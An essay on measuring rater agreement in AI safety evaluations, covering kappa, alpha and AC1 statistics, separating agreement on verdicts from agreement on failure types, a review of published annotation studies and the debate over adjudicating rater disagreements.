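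The separate kappas are useful even without an overall score. For the 40 shared fails, Cohen's kappa is 0.42 for harassment, 0.19 for dangerous advice and 0.09 for false claims. The last two are low because, as the table of types shows, one rater chose dangerous advice and the other chose a false claim in 11 of the 20 disputed outputs. An evaluator revising the taxonomy should start with those two definitions.

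Averaging these kappas can fail for a long taxonomy, because if neither rater ever uses a type, its kappa is undefined, and so is the average. Moons and Vandervieren describe a common solution, which is to average observed agreement and chance agreement separately across types, then calculate a single kappa from the two averages.

### Panels of three or more

Fleiss' kappa extends the method to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree. With three raters, an output scores 1 if all three agree, 1/3 if two agree and 0 if all three differ. The sedative reply scores 1 for the verdict and 0 for the type. Pₒ is the average of these scores over all the outputs, and Pₑ is calculated from how often the panel used each label overall.

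Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of answers for every output, but raters choose a failure type only for outputs they fail. If one of three raters passes an output, it has only two failure-type answers. The evaluator can limit the comparison to outputs that every rater failed, or use Krippendorff's alpha, which needs only two answers per output.

Alpha works well when answers are missing at random. Zapf and colleagues deleted half of the ratings in three simulated datasets and found that the bias in alpha stayed below 1%. The bias was more than 20% for Fleiss' kappa, which has to leave out every incomplete item. But failure types are not missing at random, because a rater leaves the type blank after passing an output. With alpha, the evaluator can keep that output in the sample, but only the raters who failed it contribute a type.

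For two raters with unordered labels and no missing answers, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not identical, though James writes that they are equivalent. Alpha estimates chance agreement from both raters' answers combined, while kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies. On the 40 shared fails, alpha is 0.24 and kappa is 0.23. The gap can be larger when the raters use the labels at very different rates.

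### Agreement on severity

On a severity scale, a 5 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa count all disagreements equally, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends Krippendorff's alpha for ordered ratings from a panel.

Suppose two raters score the severity of four failures. One gives 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the other gives 4, 5, 1 and 2. Their scores never match, so Cohen's kappa is −0.33, although both raters separate the two serious failures from the two mild ones. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. It is 0.43 with linear weights, which penalize each disagreement in proportion to the gap between the scores, and 0.80 with quadratic weights, which use the square of the gap. The evaluator should therefore choose the weights before seeing the data and report them with the result. Alpha involves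 a similar choice of distance.

Correlation is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement because, as James points out, two raters can be perfectly correlated while one consistently scores higher than the other. If a developer investigates every failure with a score of 4 or more, a constant one-point difference between raters could change which failures qualify.

Since only scores for the same failure are comparable, the sample shrinks to the cases in which both raters recorded that type.

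Reports should also state whether a figure applies to one rater's score or to the panel's average. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 (95% interval 0.535 to 0.604) for a single annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4. The panel's average had a reliability of 0.802, measured with a different coefficient. Averages are steadier because individual errors partly cancel out, so the 0.802 is a poor measure of how closely any two annotators agreed.

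### Dividing the disagreement on a single output

Kappa and alpha describe a set of outputs. For one output, an evaluator can use entropy, which measures how widely the raters' answers spread:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of raters who gave answer x. Entropy is 0 bits when all raters give the same answer and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers.

Let V be the verdict and T the primary type, with "none" as the type for a pass. The share of raters who give a particular verdict and type is the share who give that verdict multiplied by the share of those raters who name that type, or p(v,t) = p(v) × p(t|v). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the raters gives:

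H(V,T) = H(V) + H(T|V)

The total spread is the spread of verdicts, H(V), plus the spread of failure types among raters who gave the same verdict, H(T|V). All three raters failed the sedative reply, so H(V) = 0. They named three different types in the first pass, so H(T|V) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and all of the disagreement is about the type.

| Answers from three raters | Verdict part | Type part | Total |
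|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, harassment, false claim | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Pass, advice, harassment | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Pass, harassment, harassment | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

The first two rows have the same total (the parts are rounded), but in the second row the verdict contributes more than half of it. Averaging over outputs gives a similar breakdown for a whole evaluation. Each of the 30 mismatches between Raters A and B adds one bit, so the average over 100 outputs is 0.30 bits, with 0.10 from verdicts and 0.20 from types. Raters C and D also average 0.30 bits, but all of it comes from verdicts.

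Entropy does not correct for chance, and with only three raters it is a crude estimate of how a larger panel would divide. It also treats all types as equally different, so a disagreement between two overlapping types counts as much as one between two unrelated types.

### When almost every output passes

If nearly all outputs pass, raters can agree almost all the time and still have a kappa close to zero. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They asked six language models to rate chatbot responses on safety and five other criteria. Each model rated the same responses in English and in five translations, so a consistent judge would have given each response the same rating in all six languages.

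Cohere's model Command-A rated the safety of one set of responses about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Its ratings matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09.

Alpha is low despite 98.67% agreement because one label dominated. If the 98.67% is an average over pairs of languages, the observed disagreement is 0.0133, and an alpha of 0.09 implies an expected disagreement of about 0.0146. Ratings with the same mix of labels would therefore have matched about 98.5% of the time by chance. The rarer label must have made up less than 1% of the ratings, and the same response seldom received it in several languages.

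Claude Haiku 4.5 matched less often on the same task (80.04%) but had an alpha of 0.58 because its ratings were more mixed. GPT-4o-Mini matched 100% of the time but had no alpha because it always gave the same label, which provides no evidence that it can tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

Human panels can produce the same pattern. Suppose Raters A and B judge 100 outputs from a safer chatbot. Both pass 90 and fail one, while Rater A alone fails five and Rater B alone fails four. They agree on 91% of the outputs, slightly more than before, but the verdict kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.13. They agree on only one of the ten outputs that either rater failed.

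Some statisticians think that kappa is too low in such cases and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Fleiss' kappa for those answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, because estimated chance agreement was about 79% for kappa and about 21% for AC1. The two statistics differ much less when the labels are balanced. For the Polish index, where 61% of the articles were positive cases, the pooled kappa was 0.74 and AC1 was 0.76.

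Moons and Vandervieren describe the dispute behind this choice. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance from all the ratings, as if the raters had guessed every time. Kraemer and colleagues respond that high reliability is hard to achieve when the cases are nearly all alike. Their point matters more for a safety panel, whose job is to find failures. In the safer chatbot example, AC1 would be 0.90 even though the raters agreed on only one failing output.

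Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement. A safety panel should also report how many outputs both raters failed and how many only one failed. If there are too few fails to judge agreement, the evaluator can add outputs that are more likely to fail, but should exclude them from any estimate of how often the chatbot fails in normal use.

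## How often do panels agree on the verdict and differ on the failure type?

In the closest studies, which covered Arabic prompts, YouTube videos and pairs of sentences, raters who agreed that something was harmful disagreed about the kind of harm in 6% to 82% of cases. Much of that range comes from how each study asked about the type and what it counted as a match. None of the studies measured how often people who had all failed an AI output chose the same failure type for it, which is what a safety panel needs to know.

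### Confirming a proposed type

*SalamahBench* reports separate figures for harmfulness and category. Two native Arabic-speaking safety experts independently judged 500 randomly sampled prompts, each with a proposed category. They decided whether each prompt was harmful and, if so, whether its proposed category was right. The researchers then derived a final label from the two answers.

| Judgment | Prompts | Same answer | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) |
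|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or not | 500 | 94.4% | 0.820 (0.754 to 0.880) |
| Proposed category right or not | 291 | 94.2% | 0.839 (0.757 to 0.908) |
| Final label | 500 | 91.0% | 0.888 (0.855 to 0.918) |

The middle row is a form of conditional type agreement. Both experts judged 390 prompts harmful, but 99 of these were in the "Others" group and had no specific category to confirm. The experts disagreed about the category of 17 of the remaining 291 prompts, or about 6%.

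The experts only had to accept or reject one suggestion, which is easier than choosing from the benchmark's eleven named categories. This may be why the category looks no harder to judge than the verdict.

Shared rejections can hide disagreement too. The published figures imply that each expert rejected roughly a quarter of the proposed categories, and that both rejected the same one for about 60 prompts. These shared rejections count as agreement, although the experts never said which category they would have used instead.

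The final label has the lowest raw agreement but the highest kappa, because chance agreement is only about 20% with twelve possible labels, compared with about 69% for the harmfulness question. But the experts didn't choose among the twelve labels themselves. When both confirmed a category, their answers were automatically given the same label from the dataset, so the 0.888 is weak evidence that they would have picked the same label unprompted.

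The researchers relied on these results to assign only one annotator to each of the other 10,254 prompts, which cut the annotation work by 47.7%. That is reasonable if the only question is whether a proposed category is acceptable, but the results are weaker evidence that two people would classify the prompts alike.

The experts in this exercise were also rating prompts, which can fail in different ways from responses. *SalamahBench* does include human ratings of 1,440 model responses, with a kappa of 0.714 when the safety label was safe or unsafe and 0.598 when it had three values. The annotators recorded whether each response was a refusal and which variety of Arabic it used, but not the type of harm. After adjudication, 610 of the responses counted as unsafe. Asking annotators for the type of harm in those 610 would have produced a conditional type kappa from a fairly large sample of model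 outputs.

### Choosing from six types

In *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025), raters decided whether each of 19,422 YouTube videos was harmful and, if so, assigned it one or more of six categories: information, hate and harassment, addictive, clickbait, sexual and physical harms. The videos came mostly from searches and channels likely to turn up harmful material.

The "domain experts" in *MetaHarm* were ten communication and media students with extensive training in the harm categories. Each video normally had one student rater, but 2,225 had at least two. For those videos, *MetaHarm* reports agreement of 0.88 on whether a video was harmful and 0.76 on its categories.

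The 0.88 for the verdict is the share of matching answers, while the 0.76 for the type is Cohen's kappa, so the gap between them doesn't measure a drop in agreement. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024), the companion paper, also reports a kappa for the verdict. It is only 0.37, which the paper attributes to the large share of harmful videos in the sample, about 81%. A reader who compared the two kappas would conclude that the students agreed more on type than on the verdict.

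Neither comparison is reliable. The comparison of category labels included "harmless" and "unavailable" as well as the six harms, so it mixes agreement on the verdict with agreement on the failure type. The verdict figures are also slightly inconsistent. The companion paper reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.72, but 88% agreement on two labels gives an AC1 of at least 0.76. The figures probably come from slightly different sets of ratings.

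The results for individual categories are more useful. The students had further training after the first measurement, and the researchers then measured agreement again.

| Category | First measurement | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Sexual | 78.0% | 95.4% |
| Clickbait | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| Physical | 71.8% | 89.7% |
| Information | 71.1% | 91.4% |
| Hate and harassment | 58.8% | 85.2% |

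At first, the students agreed least about hate and harassment. After more training, they agreed least about clickbait, which had started in third place. A single figure for agreement on type would not have shown the 29-point gap between categories or the change in which category had the lowest agreement.

It's less clear what the percentages count. If a video that neither student placed in a category counted as a match for that category, the first column would imply an average of nearly 1.6 mismatched categories per video, which is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.76. The figures make more sense if they cover only the videos that at least one student placed in the category. In that case, the 58.8% for hate and harassment would mean that only one student chose that category for about two in five of those videos.

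The percentages show where the students disagreed, but not which other category they chose. Overlaps in the definitions suggest some possibilities. Defamatory content about a specific person belongs to hate and harassment, while "defamation videos" are an example of gossip under clickbait. A false rumor about a celebrity could also count as information harm. Since the students could assign several categories, some mismatches may have occurred because one student stopped after the first category that fit.

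### The same verdict score, very different types

The crowdworkers' ratings of the same videos come closer to a case where raters agree on the verdict and differ on the failure type. Jo and colleagues recruited 544 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had three of them rate each video. At least two of the three workers called 12,668 videos harmful. For 4,976 of those videos (39.3%), no two workers chose the same category.

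If three workers each picked one of the six categories at random, there would be about a 56% chance that no two of them matched. If only two of the three had called the video harmful, the chance that those two differed would be about 83%. The crowdworkers matched more often than that, but they still often gave a clear verdict with no clear type. Each worker could also choose several categories, which should have made a match more likely.

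Jo and colleagues then compared the trained students' labels with the crowd's majority labels and with labels from the AI model GPT-4-Turbo. They ran the model three times on each video and took its majority answer. The crowd and the model each matched the students' verdict on 66.0% of videos, but they differed widely in how often they matched the students' categories.

| | Crowdworkers | GPT-4-Turbo |
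|---|---|---|
| Videos that the students called harmful | 13,071 | 14,487 |
| Share also called harmful | 74.9% | 64.1% |
| Share with exactly the same categories | 13.6% | 39.0% |
| Exact category matches as a share of shared fails | 18% | 61% |

The last row is the third divided by the second, since two sources can match on categories only if they match on the verdict. It shows how often two sources named exactly the same harms when they agreed that a video was harmful. A reader who saw only the tied verdict scores would have no reason to expect a threefold difference.

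The comparison requires an exact match, so if a student chose hate and the crowd chose both hate and information, it counts as a complete miss. The crowd's 18% also includes videos on which the workers had no majority category. Excluding them would raise the share to about 30%, assuming they were as common among the shared fails as in the whole dataset. Most videos had only one student rater, so a mismatch doesn't show who was right.

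Low effort probably explains part of the crowd's disagreement. Workers received $2 for a task that included 25 videos, and the median worker finished in a little over 18 minutes, which is less than 45 seconds per video. Krippendorff's alpha among the three workers was only 0.21. The researchers later raised the pay to $6 and had crowdworkers rate a new set of 800 videos, half of them harmful. The share of exact category matches rose to 40.1%. Higher pay may not explain all of the improvement, because the mix of videos also changed, but the result suggests that the 39.3% with no majority type is too high an estimate for a careful panel.

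GPT-4-Turbo's three runs lacked a majority category for only 1.0% of the videos it called harmful, and their alpha was 0.78. Repeated runs of one model tend to interpret the video and the categories in the same way, so their agreement measures the model's consistency rather than agreement among independent raters. GPT-4-Turbo still chose a different category from the students for about two in five of the videos that both called harmful.

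Disagreement over type also changed which category of harm was most common. For the same videos, it was clickbait in the students' ratings and information harm in the crowdworkers'. In the *MetaHarm* files that combine the three sources, a video can be listed as harmful without any category if the sources agree that it is harmful but disagree on the type.

### The same label with different reasons

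In work on language inference, Hong and colleagues grouped items by how four annotators had split on the label, then calculated how often pairs of annotators gave explanations in the same category.

| Labels from the four annotators | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three against one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two against two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two the same, two others different | 0.50 | 0.54 |

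In LiveNLI, the match between annotators' reasons was only 0.08 higher when all four chose the same label than when they used three different labels. This comparison rests on a small sample, because the four agreed on just 25 of the 115 items.

VariErr shows a stronger connection, possibly because its annotators often answered "neutral" (the hypothesis could be true or false) and explained that the premise did not mention the relevant fact. If people usually choose a label for the same reason, two people who choose it will often agree on the reason too. Similarly, a safety panel would probably agree more on failure type if most of its failing outputs contained the same obvious hazard.

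In both datasets, conditional kappa was lower for reasons given the label than for labels given the reason. The categories partly explain this, because someone who says the premise doesn't mention a fact will usually answer "neutral".

One trained person, not the annotators, sorted the explanations into categories, and a second person sorted 100 from each dataset as a check. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.828 for LiveNLI and 0.792 for VariErr. So even if four annotators had reasoned identically, the sorter would sometimes have put their explanations in different categories. A safety panel avoids this error when raters choose the failure types themselves, but the raters may then understand the definitions differently. We can't tell from these results which problem is larger.

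Agreement on failure type also depends on the individual habits of the raters on a panel. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, while another did so in 20%. Because of that 34-point gap, their categories could match on at most about 66% of explanations. One pair's type agreement is therefore a weak basis for predicting another's.

Raters can also agree on the reason and differ on the verdict. In one LiveNLI item, the premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators gave nearly the same reason, that the text doesn't specify whether the hunches were realistic, but one answered "either" and the other "false".

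Two safety raters could notice the same mockery in a chatbot's reply, but only one might think it serious enough to fail the reply. If the form asks for a failure type only after a fail, it records their disagreement over the verdict but not what they both noticed. Studies that compare types only among replies that both raters failed can't detect this agreement.

### Leaving the type out

Machine translation researchers have been classifying errors by type for longer. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, annotators mark each error, choose a category for it and rate its severity. Error Span Annotation (ESA), introduced in 2024, keeps the marked passages and severity ratings but drops the categories, which makes annotation faster and reduces the need for specialists.

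The change suits a contest between translation systems, because MQM scores depend mainly on the number and severity of errors. A safety panel could make the same change if it only had to rank chatbots. But a developer fixing a chatbot would then have to work out the failure types from the marked passages, without knowing whether the raters would have agreed on them.

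## Why do raters name different failures, and should discussion settle it?

A short discussion can clear up a misread sentence, but it may not reconcile two people who want different things from a chatbot. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Sign in the ratings | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure: a rater misunderstands the task or makes a slip | The rater's fails follow something the instructions exclude | Training, quality control and clearer task instructions |
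| Policy ambiguity: the wording leaves room for interpretation | Raters apply different but reasonable rules to a case the policy doesn't settle | A clearer policy, with guidance on edge cases |
| Value pluralism: raters hold different views of what is harmful | Groups of raters differ consistently in what they fail | Deliberation about how to accommodate the different views |

The sedative reply could produce all three. Missing the word "not" is an operational failure. A policy that doesn't say whether mockery counts as harassment is ambiguous. Two raters might also understand the policy the same way and still disagree about whether humiliating a distressed user is a harm or only bad manners.

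### Inferring a rater's rules from verdicts

Collecting reasons takes time, and people can't always say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each rater's rules from their verdicts alone. They applied the method to part of DICES, in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations:

1. The researchers list features that could matter to safety, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: asks a follow-up question".
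2. A language model marks which features each conversation contains.
3. An algorithm finds combinations of features that predict when a particular rater will answer "unsafe".
4. The researchers compare these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels for the same conversations.

Some raters failed conversations because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. The task was to judge only the chatbot's response, so the researchers classed this as an operational failure. Other raters failed responses that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had passed these responses, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers classed the disagreement as policy ambiguity. In both cases the algorithm found the unusual rule, but a person had to compare it with the instructions to identify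 the cause.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for value pluralism by fitting rules to the majority verdict within each demographic group. Under one rule, found for millennials but not for older raters, a chatbot fails if it responds to false claims with kindness and a change of subject. The rule applied to a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and then asked about Mount Everest. But the researchers also give changing the subject as an example of policy ambiguity. They acknowledge that the two causes of disagreement can blur, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

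The inferred rules are approximations. For five AI models acting as raters, rules of this kind predicted 71% to 83% of the verdicts on new texts. In one check, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the inferred rules reflected this difference.

The method needs many verdicts from each rater, so it can't explain a disagreement over a single reply. It could still help with failure types, because an evaluator can trace each predicted fail to a particular rule and might find that two raters fail the same replies under different rules. But Oesterling and colleagues modelled only overall verdicts, and they note that the method shows what raters disagree about but not why.

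### Different views or unreliable answers?

*VariErr NLI* asked annotators to review their own earlier answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* builds a statistical framework that explains why such a review is useful. The label that rater *i* gives to output *j* on occasion *t* depends on five things:

label = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

- μⱼ is the reading of the output that raters share.
- δᵢⱼ is this rater's own lasting departure from that reading.
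- βⱼ is how ambiguous or difficult the output is for everyone.
- ρᵢ is the rater's steady habits, such as missing subtle cues.
- σᵢⱼₜ is momentary lapses, for example from tiredness.

Together, μ and δ represent what the rater believes, and the other terms affect how reliably the label reflects that belief. δ and ρ are easy to confuse because a rater who finds sarcasm offensive but often overlooks it may give the same labels as a rater who doesn't mind sarcasm. On review, only the rater who overlooked the sarcasm should reject the earlier label.

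The researchers tested the framework on the *VariErr* data. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, but this result is partly circular because the researchers identified those items from the annotations. A more revealing result is that annotators were less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items (the odds were 0.68 times as high), as we would expect if they disagreed because they held different views.

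The researchers also modelled who accepted whose explanations. If disagreement comes mainly from hard items, acceptance should vary most between items. If it comes from different ways of reading, certain pairs of people should consistently accept or reject each other's explanations. The variance was 0.94 for items and 0.23 for pairs. It was 1.16 for the people judging, some of whom were stricter than others, and 0.02 for the people whose explanations they judged.

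The researchers conclude that individual views describe this task better than a single shared truth does. That conclusion seems too strong, because item variance was four times pair variance and the strictness estimate is based on four people. The researchers also caution that two annotators may agree consistently because they learned the same shortcut, not because they share a perspective.

They recommend clarifying the items and instructions when disagreement comes mostly from hard items, and learning more about the raters and preserving their disagreement when it comes mostly from stable differences between people. A safety panel could run the same analysis on a second pass in which raters accept or reject one another's failure types. However, three raters form only six combinations of judge and judged, too few for a reliable estimate.

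### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Experts in the same profession may still look for different things when they rate responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

The psychiatrists first had a 90-minute calibration session, in which they reviewed the scales, practised on other examples and discussed their differences. Each then independently rated every response on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. A rubric described all five levels of each factor.

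The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the responses. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Under the guideline the researchers used, anything below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | Single-rater reliability | Krippendorff's alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
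|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
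| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The paper describes the direction of its two harm scales inconsistently. In the rubric, a severity score of 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. The likelihood scale also runs from near-certain harm at 1 to none at 5. But in discussing the results, Jafari and colleagues treat higher scores as more harm and conclude that Rater C saw the responses as the most harmful. By the rubric, which the raters had on screen, Rater C saw them as the least harmful and Rater B as the most. The reliability figures stay the same, but Rater C no longer looks uniformly harsh.

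Alpha was negative for boundaries (95% interval −0.244 to −0.160), the factor that covers how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits and advises professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. A constant gap like this is enough to push alpha below zero. If three raters gave every response a 4, a 4 and a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though they all ranked the responses the same way. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. That describes the raters' overall levels better than their reactions to particular responses, because the small positive intraclass correlation means that their scores tended to rise and fall together very slightly.

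Raters disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Ratings differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap of 0.137 between suicide and ADHD is modest on a five-point scale but unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256). The abstract says raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but the figure for reinforcing hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

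Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with each psychiatrist suggested three clinical frameworks:

- **Rater A** put safety first and asked whether a response could hurt someone. A response that avoided harm could score well even if it did little to help.
- **Rater B** cared most about whether the user would stay engaged and seek help, so a safe but cold response could be a serious failure.
- **Rater C** emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, Rater C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

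Raters with these priorities could easily name different failure types. On the sedative reply, Rater A might choose the dangerous dose, Rater B the mockery and Rater C the lack of any reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor.

But the study had only one psychiatrist per framework, so it can't separate the effect of a clinical framework from that of personal habit. Each rater scored each response only once, so nobody knows how consistently they would repeat their own scores. The interviews are good evidence that differing views contributed to the disagreement, but they can't show how much of it was error.

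### The case against adjudication

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help, for three reasons. The raters had already discussed the scales and practised together, and longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. If the differences come from clinical frameworks, settling them would require someone to give up a defensible professional position. And adjudication assumes there is a correct answer to find, but Rater B said in the interview that there is "no blood test for a good response."

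They propose that raters declare their framework before they start. The evaluator would then report ratings by framework, so a reader could see how a safety-first psychiatrist and an engagement-centred one judged the same response. For a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis hotline, the evaluator could give more weight to the framework that suits it. Strong disagreement could also trigger human review or make the chatbot behave more cautiously.

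Raters can easily declare a framework, but the usual professional labels may not be enough. Raters A and B both listed their theoretical orientation as "biopsychosocial", meaning they consider biological, psychological and social causes together. Yet Rater A gave the higher score in 46% of their comparisons and Rater B in only 16%. A more useful declaration would state what the rater looks for first and what would make a response unacceptable. But raters may not describe their own priorities accurately, so the evaluator should check the declarations against the ratings.

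### The case for adjudication

Some disagreements have a correct answer. If Rater 3 overlooked a "not" in the sedative reply, pointing to the word would settle the matter without anyone having to change their principles. The *VariErr* annotators withdrew some of their own answers on a second look, without any discussion.

Unclear rules can also be fixed, and the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries may be partly due to them. Rater A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, while Rater C wanted an explicit reminder. The rubric requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, which seems to favour Rater C. But it describes a 2 as both lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a response that only lacks the disclaimer has no obvious score. A sentence of guidance might have brought the raters' scores much closer, even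 if they still disagreed about what chatbots *should* say.

The Stanford study is also limited as evidence against adjudication because it didn't include any. Its raters calibrated on other examples before rating, whereas adjudication starts from a particular disputed output, when the raters know exactly where they differ.

Developers also have a practical reason to settle disputes. They want an output to receive the same judgment under their safety policy whichever raters assess it. If raters apply the same rule differently, a developer can't tell whether a change in the results came from the chatbot or the panel.

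The worry about conformity is still reasonable, but an evaluator can test for it. After a discussion, the evaluator writes down the clarified rule and gives it to new raters who took no part in the discussion. If they agree on fresh outputs more often than raters using the old rule, the clarified rule itself improves agreement. If only the original panel agrees more, its members may have learned to follow one another.

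### Whose judgment does the evaluator want?

Whether adjudication is appropriate depends largely on the purpose of the ratings. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the evaluator sets out one view in the guidelines and asks raters to apply it. In descriptive annotation, the evaluator wants the raters' own views, so differences between them are part of the result.

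A prescriptive panel should normally investigate and settle its disagreements, because each one may reveal a mistake or a gap in the policy. On a descriptive panel, discussion would alter the opinions the evaluator wants to collect, though discussion can still correct mistakes such as a rater using a scale backwards.

Judging the prompt can be a rater's mistake or a finding, depending on the panel's purpose. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. Although the instructions gave priority to the image, many raters commented on the prompt, and some noted that a racist prompt had produced a harmless picture. Wang and colleagues say current evaluation frameworks neglect this reasoning, which they call a significant oversight. Some raters in DICES also judged the user's message, which Oesterling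 and colleagues called an operational failure. Both interpretations make sense, because Wang and colleagues wanted to learn how people think about safety, while Oesterling and colleagues were comparing raters with an expert standard.

In one example from the image study, the prompt and image involved a racial slur against Black people. Every Black rater labelled the image safe, and every other rater labelled it unsafe. If the raters had been asked to reach consensus through discussion, one group might have given way, and the final label would not have shown that the two groups had disagreed.

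The psychiatrists' task mixed the two approaches. The rubric prescribed what each score meant, but it partly defined correctness by professional experience and common sense, which invited personal judgment. Jafari and colleagues' position is justified if the aim was to learn how psychiatrists differ. But a developer who wanted to know whether responses met a written rule about disclaimers would have good reason to adjudicate disagreements.

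A safety panel can combine the approaches if the form makes clear which one each field uses. The evaluator might prescribe the failure types, since the policy defines them, and ask for personal views on severity. The panel could then settle whether the remark about doctors meets the definition of a false claim without agreeing on how bad it is. When a dispute depends on values that the policy doesn't address, the person responsible for the policy should decide and record the decision. Otherwise the most persuasive rater may in effect decide the policy for everyone.

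### Objections outside the taxonomy

Adjudication can also fail because the right failure type isn't on the list. Raters in the image study answered questions about bias, sexual content and violence, and could add comments. Wang and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments and found many objections that didn't fit those categories.

Some raters found distorted faces disturbing, and one took a distortion to be "indicative of pain". Others objected when an image didn't match its prompt. Raters mentioned fear 233 times in their comments. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images labelled as not harmful.

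A rater whose objection is not among the listed failure types has to choose the nearest type, leave the box empty or pass the output. For example, two raters might fail an image of a badly distorted face, with one choosing "violence" and the other "bias". A discussion limited to those two types could end in agreement on "violence" even if both raters objected to the distortion itself. Their comments could help them notice that they shared this objection.

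Raters may also be thinking of different people. Wang and colleagues asked raters how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it. On average, every group they compared gave higher scores for others, but the gap on the 0-to-4 scale ranged from 0.14 among Black raters to 0.39 among Latinx raters. The question didn't specify who the "others" were. On a panel judging the sedative reply, one rater might picture a user who will follow the advice, while another pictures a user who will only be hurt by the insult.

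These comments can't show how common each objection is, because raters left them on only 16.8% of the images they judged and a third of raters left none. Some objections are specific to images. But comments like these are enough to identify a missing category, and an evaluator can then add it to the form and count how often raters use it.

Until the policy changes, a prescriptive panel shouldn't fail an output for something the policy allows. It can still record the objection under "Other", with a reason. For the sedative reply, "Other" might be the only place for a rater to note that the chatbot never urged a user in pain to call a doctor.

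## What happens when the panel votes on each failure type?

An evaluator who wants a table of confirmed failures might count a type only when most raters name it. Suppose the evaluator applies this rule to the first forms for the sedative reply and reads every blank as a "no".

| | Dangerous advice | Harassment | False claim | Fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
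| Rater 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The panel agrees unanimously that the reply fails, but votes against each of the three failure types. Under this panel's rule, a reply fails only if it contains at least one of those failures, so the last row contradicts itself even though each rater's form is consistent. If a thousand replies received forms like these, the evaluator could publish a failure rate of 100% alongside a table showing no failures of any type.

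### A paradox from the courts

Legal scholars call this problem the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the standard example of three judges hearing a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts the contract but not the breach, another accepts the breach but not the contract, and the third accepts both. Each point wins two votes to one, which would make the defendant liable, but only one judge would vote for liability.

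A safety panel's verdict has the same structure as the contract case, where every condition must hold. A reply passes only if it is free of dangerous advice, harassment and false claims, so any one of these failures is enough to reject it.

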